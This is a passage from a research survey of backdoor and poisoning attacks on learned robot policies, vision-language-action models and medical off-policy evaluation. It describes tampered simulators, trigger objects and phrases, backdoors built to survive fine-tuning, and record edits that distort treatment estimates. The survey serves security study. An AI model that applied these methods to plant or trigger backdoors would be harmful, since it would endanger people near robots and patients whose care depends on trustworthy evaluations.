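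Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Agility Robotics trains its humanoid, Digit, in NVIDIA's simulators, and NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) lists the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler as customers. GXO also plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids made by Apptronik in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

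Companies sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds, according to an industry press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most humanoids still do specialised jobs, often with a person controlling them remotely, according to the same release. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that most buyers wanted them for developing AI models. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in factories at about five million. These totals don't show how many robots run a learned policy.

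Robot training in simulators is spreading from walking to manual tasks. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes robots that practise aligning gears and connecting cables in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's free, open-source training software. When many companies train on the same software, one tampered copy could reach all of them. However, anyone can inspect open-source code, which makes tampering riskier for the attacker.

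### Daze: punishing the agent without touching its rewards

A simulator's developer usually can't see or change the rewards, so they can't use the methods in the previous sections. Rathbun and colleagues built an attack for this case, called Daze, which changes what happens to the agent instead.

Daze is a layer of code between the agent and the simulator. On a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to the agent's observation. The next step depends on how the agent responds:

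- If the agent takes the target action, Daze ignores the command. The simulated world stays as it was, and the agent receives the same observation without the trigger and chooses again.
- If the agent does anything else, it loses control for a while. The simulator carries out random actions in place of the agent's commands, and Daze marks the observations with a second signal, such as noise in the image.

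The rewards still reflect what the simulated robot actually did. A robot that moves at random usually does badly, so disobedience leads to low rewards.

Take the warehouse robot in front of a pallet that carries the trigger. Braking leads to a future return of 10 and accelerating to a crash and a return of 0. The target action is to accelerate, and a disobedient robot loses control for one step. Ignoring the discount for the extra step, the robot compares:

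- accelerating: Daze ignores the command, the trigger vanishes, and the robot brakes = 10
- braking: the simulator picks one of the two actions at random = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The robot learns to accelerate when the trigger appears because doing so never has consequences in the simulator. In the real world, nothing intercepts the command, so the robot hits the pallet.

The attacker doesn't need to know that braking was the right choice. It is enough that choosing at random is worse than choosing well. Rathbun and colleagues state this as an assumption about the task. They call a policy reasonable if, in every state s,

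V(s; π) > E[ Q(s, a; π) ]

where the average is over actions a picked uniformly at random. The assumption is that for every policy that fails this test somewhere, there is a reasonable policy that is worth more in every state. In other words, acting at random is never part of the best policy.

They then prove two theorems about any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator:

1. It takes the target action in every triggered state.
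2. It is also optimal for the original task in every ordinary state.

The second follows almost directly from the first, because an agent that always obeys the trigger never loses control and so experiences the original task, apart from the triggers.

The assumption can fail, for example when two routes to the loading dock are equally long and picking one at random does not lengthen the trip. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such cases, since a robot that loses control will probably reach a state where random actions do matter. This is plausible for robots, which tend to fall over or hit things when they move at random. A more serious limitation, which *SleeperNets* shares, is that training a neural network may not produce an optimal policy.

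### Results in simulation

In the experiments, the time without control increases with the distance between the agent's action and the target. This guides the agent towards the target action even if it has never taken that exact action. An attack counts as successful if every part of the command is within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The table shows averages over five training runs, with the trigger on 1 percent of steps. The returns were measured without the trigger. The last two tasks are simulated versions of tasks the team later tried on real robots.

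| Task | Clean agent: return | Daze: success | Daze: return | *TrojDRL*: success | *TrojDRL*: return | *SleeperNets*: success | *SleeperNets*: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,736 | 92.4% | 1,628 | 20.3% | 604 | 3.3% | 1,511 |
| Hopper | 2,085 | 94.1% | 2,322 | 25.6% | 985 | 7.5% | 1,932 |
| Reacher | −5.4 | 98.5% | −5.1 | 65.5% | −15.8 | 0.0% | −5.3 |
| Turtlebot crossing | 238 | 92.3% | 227 | 65.5% | 224 | 99.8% | 159 |
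| Fetch waiter | 441 | 93.2% | 393 | 5.4% | 375 | 74.5% | 404 |

Daze was the only attack that worked reliably in all five tasks, and it had little effect on normal performance. It also had less access than the other two attacks.

The comparison favors Daze, though, because *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous commands by making the false reward depend on the distance from the target. They note that the two attacks' poor results may mean reward poisoning needs a better adaptation. They did not test *UNIDOOR*, which was built to handle continuous commands. On Atari games, where no adaptation was needed, Daze succeeded 97.6 to 99.9 percent of the time, about the same as *SleeperNets*.

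The 1 percent poisoning rate also leaves out the steps on which the agent had lost control. These made up another 0.3 percent of training in Hopper, 2.0 percent in Half-Cheetah and 2.3 percent in the Turtlebot crossing. Rathbun and colleagues say that higher poisoning rates did not help the other attacks, so these extra steps probably don't explain Daze's lead.

The length of the punishment mattered more than the number of triggers. In a separate set of Hopper runs, lengthening the punishment eightfold raised the success rate from 40 to 92 percent. Showing the trigger on 2 percent of steps instead of 1 percent then lowered the rate to 86 percent.

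In Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher, the trigger was a number the researchers added to the end of the agent's observation to mark triggered steps and steps without control. No sensor on a real robot would produce this number. These three tasks therefore show that an agent can learn to respond to a perfectly clear signal, but not that it would recognise a real object.

### The foam cross

In both robot tasks, the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. The robots' policies took as input the last eight images from a depth camera, which records how far away things are. During training in the simulator, the team slightly varied the trigger's position, size and depth values.

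In the crossing task, a Turtlebot2 (a low, wheeled research robot) has to wait at a junction until another Turtlebot2 has passed. It earns rewards for making progress and for reaching the other side, and loses 100 points for a collision. The backdoor's target action is to drive both wheels forward at full speed. In one video described by Rathbun and colleagues, the robot begins to stop for the other robot, then detects the cross, drives on and crashes.

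In the waiter task, a larger robot called Fetch carries a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The target action is to drive forward while turning sharply left. Without the cross, the robot moves slowly and keeps the ball on the plate. With the cross in view, it spins into a wall and drops the ball.

The success rates of 92.3 and 93.2 percent for these tasks come from the simulator. The hardware evidence consists of the videos and, for each task, a record of the robot's speeds during two runs. With the trigger present, the Turtlebot drove forward and almost never turned, and Fetch turned almost exclusively left. This is good evidence that the backdoor survived the move to a real robot, but it doesn't establish whether the trigger would work nine times in ten or five.

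The conditions also favoured the attack. The real spaces were nearly the same size as the simulated ones, and flat walls on all sides hid the background. The real images were noisier, but the team found this made little difference. A warehouse with people, shelves and changing light would be a harder test.

The experiments also gave the attacker more knowledge than a simulator developer would have. Rathbun and colleagues built the simulators and the tasks, and picked target actions that would cause an obvious failure in each task. A developer who releases a general-purpose simulator would have to choose the target action in advance. "Full speed ahead" is dangerous for many wheeled robots, but the same numbers sent to a robot arm might only move it to one side.

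### A printed patch on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different attack, DGBA, on a TurtleBot3, another small wheeled robot. They write that earlier attacks had been evaluated only in simulation. Rathbun and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent to transfer to robotic hardware.

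Both papers date from 2026, and neither cites the other. Rathbun and colleagues' Daze paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that took submissions in September 2025. The revised DGBA paper cites work from a conference in late October 2025. These dates suggest that Daze came first, but they don't show which team first ran its attack on a robot.

The TurtleBot3 has to drive to a goal and avoid obstacles. Its policy reads a colour image and 36 distance measurements from a laser scanner. The attacker places a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop.

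A flat patch changes the camera image but not the laser readings, which makes the attack harder. Suppose the patch is in view while the laser detects an obstacle half a metre ahead. Ordinary training has taught the policy to steer away, so the patch has to outweigh the laser reading. The attacker also can't choose the laser readings, which change with the robot's position and angle. A backdoor learned with one set of readings may fail with another.

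The Daze robots did not pose this problem because their policies used only depth-camera input, which the foam cross altered. A printed patch would not have worked, because ink doesn't change the distance to the floor. Anyone planning a physical attack therefore has to know which sensors the policy uses and find an object that affects them.

A second obstacle is the software between the policy and the wheels. It uses the full laser scan of 360 measurements to limit the robot's speed, smooth out sudden changes and brake before a collision. If the backdoored policy commands full speed towards a wall, this software may override the command. Huang and colleagues call this loss of effect "attenuation".

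Their attack starts from a policy that already drives well and retrains it in simulation. It has three main parts.

First, the patch looks different each time. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, produces the patches. During its training, random noise ε gradually replaces a clean patch p₀:

pₖ = √ᾱₖ p₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε

As k increases, ᾱₖ falls towards zero and less of the patch remains. The network learns to predict the noise, so it can later start from pure noise and remove it step by step to create a new patch. The policy learns to respond to the whole range of these patches, and the attacker prints one of them for the real robot.

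Second, the attack changes each patch's size and brightness at random and sometimes covers part of it, to imitate distance, lighting and dirt.

Third, it adds patches only to the 5 percent of steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative. The advantage is the difference between the return the agent got and the return it expected. Its size, like that of the temporal-difference error in *CS-GBA*, shows which steps most influence learning.

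The next table gives the results on the real robot. "Normal success" is how often the robot reached the goal without a collision when there was no patch.

| Attack | Normal success, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Normal success, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | not given | 93.4% | not given |
| *TrojDRL* | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| *BadRL* | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
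| *SleeperNets* | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Removing any of the three parts made the attack much less effective. With PPO, the attack success rate fell to 43.4 percent with a single fixed patch, 56.7 percent without the random changes and 51.6 percent when the attack chose steps at random. The drop with a fixed patch shows that variety matters, but a simpler source of varied patches might have worked as well as a diffusion model. Poisoning 15 percent of steps raised the attack success rate only to 89.4 percent and cut normal success to 81.6 percent.

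Huang and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran. If they ran 50 per attack, the margin of error on 83.5 percent would be about 10 percentage points and DGBA's lead over *BadRL* with PPO would be convincing, but if they ran 10, that lead could easily be luck.

The paper also gives no figures for an unpoisoned robot that sees the patch. Such a robot would sometimes do what the attacker wanted by chance, because a robot in front of an obstacle has to turn one way or the other, and its safety software may make it stop. Separate success rates for the four target behaviours would help, but the paper combines them.

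Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert altered samples into the training data, but their procedure requires more access than that. It retrains a finished policy, uses the policy's advantage estimates and adds a separate learning objective for the triggered steps. The attack would suit a supplier of pretrained policies better than someone who tampers with a dataset.

It is also unclear how much the safety software weakened the older attacks. Huang and colleagues blame it for much of the attacks' failure on the real robot, but they did not test the attacks with the software switched off or report how well they worked in simulation. The drop to 43.4 percent with a fixed patch, under the same safety software, suggests that failing to recognise the trigger was a large part of the problem. One sequence of photographs shows the robot driving past the patch and into a collision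 even though the software's collision avoidance was switched on, and the paper does not explain why the robot failed to brake.

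## Are robots run by vision-language-action models exposed too?

Yes, these robots are exposed, at least when they run openly released models that researchers can test. In simulation, several attacks make the robot fail at its task almost every time the trigger is in view. Making the robot carry out a whole task for the attacker is harder, and published attacks succeed in about half of trials on real robot arms.

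### How these models are built

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, called demonstrations. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes this further training as connecting the model's broad knowledge of objects and instructions to actions. One widely used open model, OpenVLA, learned from 970,000 real-world demonstrations. A buyer then usually fine-tunes the model, training it on a small set of demonstrations of the buyer's own tasks. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in most of the attack studies, supplies 50 demonstrations per task.

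For a typical arm, each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. The models π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, generate continuous movements instead.

The attacks in this section target training by imitation. If f(a | v, l) is the probability that the model gives to action a after seeing image v and instruction l, training minimises

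−E[ log f(a | v, l) ]

over the recorded demonstrations. This quantity is small when the model gives a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. An attacker who can add demonstrations changes the objective to

−E[ log f(a | v, l) ] − E[ log f(a⁺ | δ(v), l) ]

where the second average covers poisoned demonstrations, in which the trigger is visible and the arm takes the target action a⁺.

A recording of the wrong action is enough for this attack, whereas the attacks on reinforcement learning, including Daze, need a reward or punishment. The attacker does need access to the demonstrations or the weights, which dataset contributors and model suppliers already have.

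### Making the robot fail

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) introduced the first backdoor attack designed for vision-language-action models. The attack makes the model learn the trigger separately from the task.

In the first stage, the attacker trains the part of the model that processes images. Let h(x) be the numerical summary, or features, that it computes from an input x, and h₀(x) the features from an untouched copy. The attacker minimises

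average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² − α × average of ‖h(δ(x)) − h(x)‖²

The first term keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged. The second pushes the features of triggered images away from them, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The cosine similarity between an image's features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 before this stage to 0.21 after it, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

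In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only, so the rest never learns how to respond to the features the trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the robot's movements start out normally and then drift until it misses the object. The attacker never has to specify a wrong action, because small errors accumulate, as they do for any agent that learns by copying.

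*BadVLA* reports results for versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The ranges below cover the four groups.

| Trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Unpoisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of pixels | 95–97% of tasks completed | 0% | 95–98% |
| Red mug | 95–100% | 0–5% | 93–97% |
| Red stick | 93–100% | 0–5% | 95–97% |

The last column shows that the mug didn't simply get in the way. Another model, SpatialVLA, had a 70 percent success rate on three simpler tasks without the trigger and 0 percent with it.

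This attack needs control of the training process as well as the data. Zhou, Tie and colleagues also tried poisoning only the data, pairing the trigger with random actions, but the resulting models could not complete any task even without the trigger. Later attacks succeeded by pairing the trigger with sensible movements, so this was a weak test of data poisoning.

### Making it do what the attacker wants

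*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting these backdoors, illustrates three attacks on a robot tasked with putting two cans in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm drifts away from the cans. Under DropVLA, it reaches for a can, but the gripper opens at the wrong moment. Under GoBA, it picks up a box labelled as toxic instead of the cans and carries it off.

GoBA's result is the hardest to achieve because the arm has to complete a different task, whereas an attacker who only wants to spoil a task needs one serious enough error at any point. The arm has to approach, grasp, carry and release the right object. If it gets each stage right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole sequence only 66 percent of the time.

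*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap by running many attacks on the same three open models and LIBERO tasks. It also introduced BackdoorVLA, an attack that aims to make the robot perform a complete sequence of movements. The attack poisons 4 percent of the demonstrations by placing an object in the scene, adding the word "magic" to the instruction and replacing the recorded movements with a sequence for another task. The table compares it with BadVLA, whose trigger here is a red mug.

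| Model (simulation) | BadVLA: task fails | BackdoorVLA: chosen sequence completed | BackdoorVLA: normal tasks completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% | 75% | 88% |
| SpatialVLA | 98% | 52% | 61% |
| π0-fast, a version of π0 | 99% | 48% | 76% |

The first column of results overstates the attack's effect because it counts every failure, including those the robot would have had anyway. SpatialVLA with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 19 percent of LIBERO's long tasks when no trigger was present. By the measure used for BadVLA, the attack would score 81 percent on those tasks even if the trigger did nothing.

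The success rates behind BackdoorVLA's averages also vary widely, from 100 percent for OpenVLA on one group of tasks to 10 percent for π0-fast on another. On the long tasks, the average over the three models was 28 percent. Part of the reason is that a backdoor can't give a robot skills it lacks. SpatialVLA completed the attacker's sequence 21 percent of the time on the long tasks, about as often as it completed its normal tasks. But OpenVLA completed 77 percent of the normal long tasks and only 19 percent of the attacker's.

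Using both triggers at once worked less well than using the word alone. The word produced the chosen sequence 67 percent of the time, the object 46 percent and both together 58 percent.

An attacker may also want the robot to fail in a particular way that looks like an ordinary accident. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, trained four such failures into one model: closing the gripper too early, grasping to one side of the object, opening too early and releasing in the wrong place. Each has its own trigger phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective,". An attack counts as successful only if

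‖d − Δ‖₁ < 0.03

where d is the position of the hand relative to its proper target when the gripper opens or closes, and Δ is the offset the attacker chose.

These failures are hard to teach because the phrase is present throughout the demonstration but only a few actions change. In one example, the attacker altered just 23 actions, so the model could do well in training by ignoring the phrase. TrapVLA also trains the difference between the model's outputs with and without the phrase. On OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, early closing succeeded in 88 to 99 percent of simulated trials with this training, compared with 0 to 23 percent for ordinary poisoning. On π0.5, ordinary poisoning was already above 90 percent, so the extra training made little difference.

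The phrases sound natural, which helps hide them but also means an innocent user could say one. An attacker has to find a way to get the phrase into someone else's instruction.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

GoBA is a backdoor attack whose triggers are objects that could plausibly be lying on the table. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes demonstrations to a public dataset but has no access to the model or its training (*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, 2025). In the poisoned demonstrations, a person steers the simulated arm to pick up the trigger object and put it to one side, but the instruction is still the one for the original task.

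With about one in ten demonstrations poisoned, π0 completed the attacker's task 97.0 percent of the time and OpenVLA 58.4 percent. The loss in normal performance was negligible for both models. OpenVLA still failed at its proper task nearly every time the trigger object was present, and it often touched the object without finishing the attacker's task.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues then varied the object, using OpenVLA and a packet of cookies:

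- White packaging raised the success rate from 62 to 77 percent.
- Size barely mattered. A packet with a thousandth of the normal volume worked about as well as a full-sized one, although a model trained on one size usually ignored the others.
- Objects that are hard to grasp worked badly. With a knife as the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task 26 percent of the time and tried but failed 59 percent of the time.

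A robot that fumbles a knife may be more dangerous than one that puts it down neatly.

All these GoBA results come from simulation. Other attacks don't use visible objects as triggers. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position, and *StepTrigger* (2026) uses a legged robot's pressure and contact readings as it walks over certain terrain. The robots in *StepTrigger* get their decisions from a vision-language model.

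### Can a few demonstrations be enough?

A contributor to a large dataset might struggle to supply a tenth of it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested GoBA and BackdoorVLA with 1 percent of the demonstrations poisoned. Averaged over four models, the more effective attack got the model to complete the attacker's task 15.5 percent of the time. On π0, GoBA succeeded 13 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent in an earlier test with ten times as much poisoned data, though the trigger and target task also differed.

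In the tests that tracked each stage, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object, and failures usually came after that. With the GoBA attack on OpenVLA-OFT, about half of trials failed between lifting the object and releasing it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues blame two problems: the model sees too few examples of the attacker's task, and the far more numerous clean demonstrations pull its weights in other directions. Their attack addresses each in turn.

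First, they adjust the colour pattern, position and size of a simulated trigger object, leaving the model unchanged. They look for a version that shifts the model's attention from the words naming the proper target to the object and makes the movements the attacker wants more likely. Second, they add two small sets of extra weights to the model. They train one set only on clean demonstrations and the other only on poisoned ones, then merge both into the model so that a buyer has no separate part to remove.

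The attack succeeded 78.2 percent of the time on average in simulation. Adjusting the trigger object made the most difference. On one group of tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 86 to 20 percent when it used an unadjusted object, and from 86 to 69 percent when it used a single set of extra weights.

However, a contributor who supplies 1 percent of a dataset could not carry out this attack, because it requires the model's weights and control over its training. The attacker would be someone who sells or shares a finished model. They could poison any amount of data, and would keep the rate low mainly to protect the model's normal performance. The 15.5 percent figure is more relevant to attackers who can only contribute data.

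### Does the buyer's own training remove the backdoor?

Buyers fine-tune downloaded models on clean demonstrations, which might overwrite a backdoor. Evidence conflicts on whether the BadVLA backdoor survives this. Its creators planted it using one group of LIBERO tasks and then fine-tuned the model on another. On the new tasks, the attack success rate averaged 93 percent and never fell below 71 percent. But in *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted BadVLA in OpenVLA, fine-tuned the model on clean LIBERO tasks, and measured a success rate of only 32 percent.

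Both teams used the same formula, which compares the backdoored model with a clean one:

attack success = (1 − S₁/C₁) × (S₀/C₀)

S is the share of tasks that the backdoored model completes, and C is the share that the clean model completes, each with the trigger (1) or without it (0). The result can't exceed 100 percent. The different results must therefore come from the training. Neither paper explains the difference, which may depend on how long the buyer trains the model and which parts of it change.

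Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed an attack, INFUSE, to survive this step. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and scored how much each part changed. The score combines the average change in the part's weights, the same change scaled by each weight's influence on the error, and the change in the part's output. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. INFUSE plants the backdoor only in the stable parts and freezes everything else.

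The next table shows attack success after the buyer's clean fine-tuning.

| Model | Test tasks | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 32% | 95% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 45% | 86% |
| SpatialVLA | SimplerEnv, another simulator | 39% | 92% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Three tasks on a real arm | 37% | 80% |

Where the backdoor was placed made a large difference. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues trained it into the whole of OpenVLA instead, 42 percent of the effect survived by the same measure, and only 11 percent survived when they put it in the parts that change most.

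The figure for the real arm needs some care because even a clean robot completed only 29 percent of those tasks. The backdoored robot completed 28 percent without the trigger and 5 percent with it, so the trigger clearly had an effect.

These tests measure whether the robot still fails, which is an easier aim for an attacker than making it carry out a chosen task. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether the attacker's chosen task survives clean fine-tuning. After 5,000 steps, the attack's success rate fell from 86 to 73 percent, and normal performance fell by 5 points. But they fine-tuned on the same group of tasks they had attacked. A buyer who trained the robot for a different job might erase more of the attacker's sequence.

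### Tests on real arms

The published physical tests are small, and they count different things as success.

| Attack | Model and arm | What the attacker wanted | Normal success, no trigger | Attack success | Triggered trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | π0-fast, Franka | Put fried chicken in a bin or on a plate | 60% | 50% | Not given separately; 200 trials in the evaluation |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | π0.5, AgileX PiPER | Put a blue cup on a plate | 60% | 57.5% | 80 |
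| TrapVLA | π0.5, ROKAE | One of four gripping or releasing errors | 93–100% | 93–100% | 240 |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA-OFT, Franka | Make the task fail | 28% | 80% | Not given |

TrapVLA's results are the strongest, with 30 trials for each of four failures on two tasks. It also needs to change less of the robot's behavior than the first two attacks, since the robot does most of its normal task and goes wrong at one moment.

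In the *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* trials, the robot completed the attacker's task 46 times out of 80, after training on two poisoned demonstrations per task alongside 200 clean ones. Because there were so few trials, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The robot also failed at its proper task in 90 percent of triggered trials, but a clean robot failed 37.5 percent of the time without the trigger. One of the four normal tasks was to put a blue bowl on the same plate used in the attacker's task, so a clean robot might occasionally have picked up the attacker's blue cup by mistake. That can't explain the results on the other three tasks, where the attack succeeded in 40 to 70 percent of trials.

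Moving from simulation to a real robot arm affected some attacks much more than others. BackdoorVLA did about as well on the arm as it had with the same model in simulation. The success rate of DropVLA, which *AttackVLA* lists under its earlier name, TabVLA, fell from more than 90 percent to 20 percent.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, ran the test closest to factory conditions. They used two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to sort screws and pack items into boxes. The triggers were common workplace objects at the edge of the camera's view, and the backdoor made the arm drop what it was carrying. With five poisoned demonstrations, the attack worked in 36 of 40 triggered runs, and the robots completed 37 of 40 runs without a trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor still worked in at least 60% of runs.

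However, only the arms were commercial. The policy was a small imitation model that the researchers trained themselves, without the web knowledge of a vision-language-action model. The larger models in the other studies were all openly released, and none of these studies attacked a model running in a company's product. Keeping weights private makes attacks such as BadVLA and INFUSE harder for outsiders, but a company may still train on demonstrations from contractors or customers. GoBA's results on π0 suggest that an attacker who supplied about a tenth of those demonstrations could plant a backdoor.

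## What has been shown for medical decisions?

No one appears to have published a test of a backdoor in an agent that recommends treatments. Researchers have shown that altered patient records can distort estimates of how well a treatment policy would work, and that a small number of false documents can corrupt a language model. The published scenarios in which hospital staff poison an AI system are hypothetical.

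### What agents have learned to recommend

Many of the experiments concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* describes the AI Clinician, a well-known system that learned from past intensive-care records what doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure-raising drugs to give. Other groups have trained policies for steroids and for heparin, which prevents blood clots. Outside sepsis, *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy for controlling blood fats that learned from 3.6 million months of treatment. In October 2026, a team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings.

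In 2026, these policies seem to be research tools rather than part of routine care. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists insulin adjustment, chemotherapy scheduling and anaesthesia control only as potential uses, and calls for tests on new patients before anyone deploys such a system. The VentPilot study assigned no patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

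A few agents learn in simulators instead. Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, used PPO to train an agent that prescribes antibiotics on a virtual ward. After 30 simulated days, the average share of resistant bacteria was 48 percent, compared with 63 percent under random prescribing. Liu has not validated these results against hospital data. Such an agent faces the same risk from a tampered simulator as a robot does, and PPO is the algorithm on which *TooBadRL* worked best. Tampering might also be hard to recognise, because even without an attack, the agent that Liu trained with the highest penalty for resistance ended up with more resistance than the others.

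### Judging a policy from old records

Because hospitals can't try out an untested policy on patients, researchers usually use old records both to learn the policy and to evaluate it. This kind of evaluation, called off-policy evaluation, estimates how patients would have fared under the new policy, using records of patients whose doctors weren't following it.

VentPilot's developers built the system from the records of 3,002 adults and checked it on another 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. A blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), stresses that this is only an association. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which describes a learned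 policy for herbal prescriptions, raises the same problem about its own results, since patients whose treatment matched the policy may have had better care overall. Off-policy estimates can therefore be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the records.

One common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would also have chosen. The weight for patient i is

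wᵢ = Π π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π is the new policy, b is the doctors' policy, and the product covers all of that patient's treatment decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes G:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose there are two patients, each with one treatment decision. The first recovered, which counts as 1, and the second did not, which counts as 0. The new policy would certainly have given both of them the treatment they received, and the doctors gave it with a probability of 0.5. Each patient's weight is then 1 / 0.5 = 2. If tampering lowers the first patient's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, that patient's weight becomes 20:

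- before: (2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (2 + 2) = 0.5
- after: (20 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (20 + 2) = 0.91

Records don't contain the probability that a doctor would choose a treatment, so evaluators estimate it with a model that predicts doctors' choices from patients' conditions. An attacker can lower this estimate without changing the recorded treatment or outcome by editing a patient's test results so that the treatment looks unusual for someone in that condition.

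Each patient has less effect on the estimate when there are more patients. If there were 1,000 patients and half of them recovered, raising one recovered patient's weight from 2 to 20 would move the estimate only from 0.500 to 0.504, while doing the same for 50 recovered patients would move it to 0.66. Long hospital stays help the attacker because the weight is a product over many decisions. Lowering the estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.4 at each of ten decisions raises the weight ninefold, from 1,024 to about 9,500.

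### Poisoning the evaluation

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested such attacks on simulated patients. Their cancer simulator uses four numbers to describe a tumour's growth, and the choice at each step is whether to give chemotherapy. The cancer dataset contained 500 patients with 30 steps each. Their HIV simulator uses six numbers to describe the patient and has four possible treatments. The HIV dataset contained 1,000 patients with 50 steps each.

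The attacker alters only the recorded states. To find the most damaging alterations, the attack uses an approximation:

change in estimate ≈ Σ Iᵢ · δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change to record i, and Iᵢ is how quickly the estimate changes as that record changes. The attacker picks the records with the largest Iᵢ and changes each as much as a size limit allows. In most of the results below, the limit was half the typical distance between two states in the dataset. An edit that moves a patient halfway towards another typical patient might look odd to a doctor reading the record, although Lobo and colleagues call such changes small.

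The attacker also has to know the whole dataset, the policy under evaluation, the discount factor, and how the evaluators estimate the doctors' choices and the value of each state. Lobo and colleagues argue that this knowledge is commonly available in healthcare, because developers often publish their models so that others can check them. This is a reasonable argument about what an attacker could read, but it leaves open how the attacker would gain the ability to edit the evaluators' copy of the records.

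The paper's introduction reports that altering 3 to 5 percent of the states produced an error of more than 340 percent in the HIV estimate. A more detailed result puts the error at 334 percent when 5 percent of the states are altered. The higher figure matches a summary of all five evaluation methods, but the caption there gives the altered share as 1.0, which would mean every state in the paper's notation and may be a mistake. The next table shows that summary, with errors as a percentage of the original estimate, and includes MountainCar, one of the textbook control tasks, for comparison.

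| Evaluation method | Cancer | HIV | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 1% | 343–441% | Under 0.1% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 3–4% | 140–893% | Under 0.1% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 9–11% | 1–2% | 98–100% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.7% | 0.1% or less | 100% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.5–0.6% | 0.1–0.2% | 47–99% |

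Bellman residual minimisation estimates the value of each state from the value of the next one, so an error in a late state spreads to earlier ones. The doubly robust method combines such estimates with importance weights, so an attacker can distort either the estimates or the weights. The per-decision methods weight each reward by the decisions made up to that point rather than by all the decisions in the stay.

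Weighted importance sampling and its consistent per-decision variant were the most robust methods in both medical simulators. Lobo and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods divide by the total weight, which limits the influence of any one record. Plain per-decision importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead. In the two-patient example, its estimate would be 1 before the tampering and 10 after, although the best possible outcome is 1. In CartPole, its error exceeded four billion percent.

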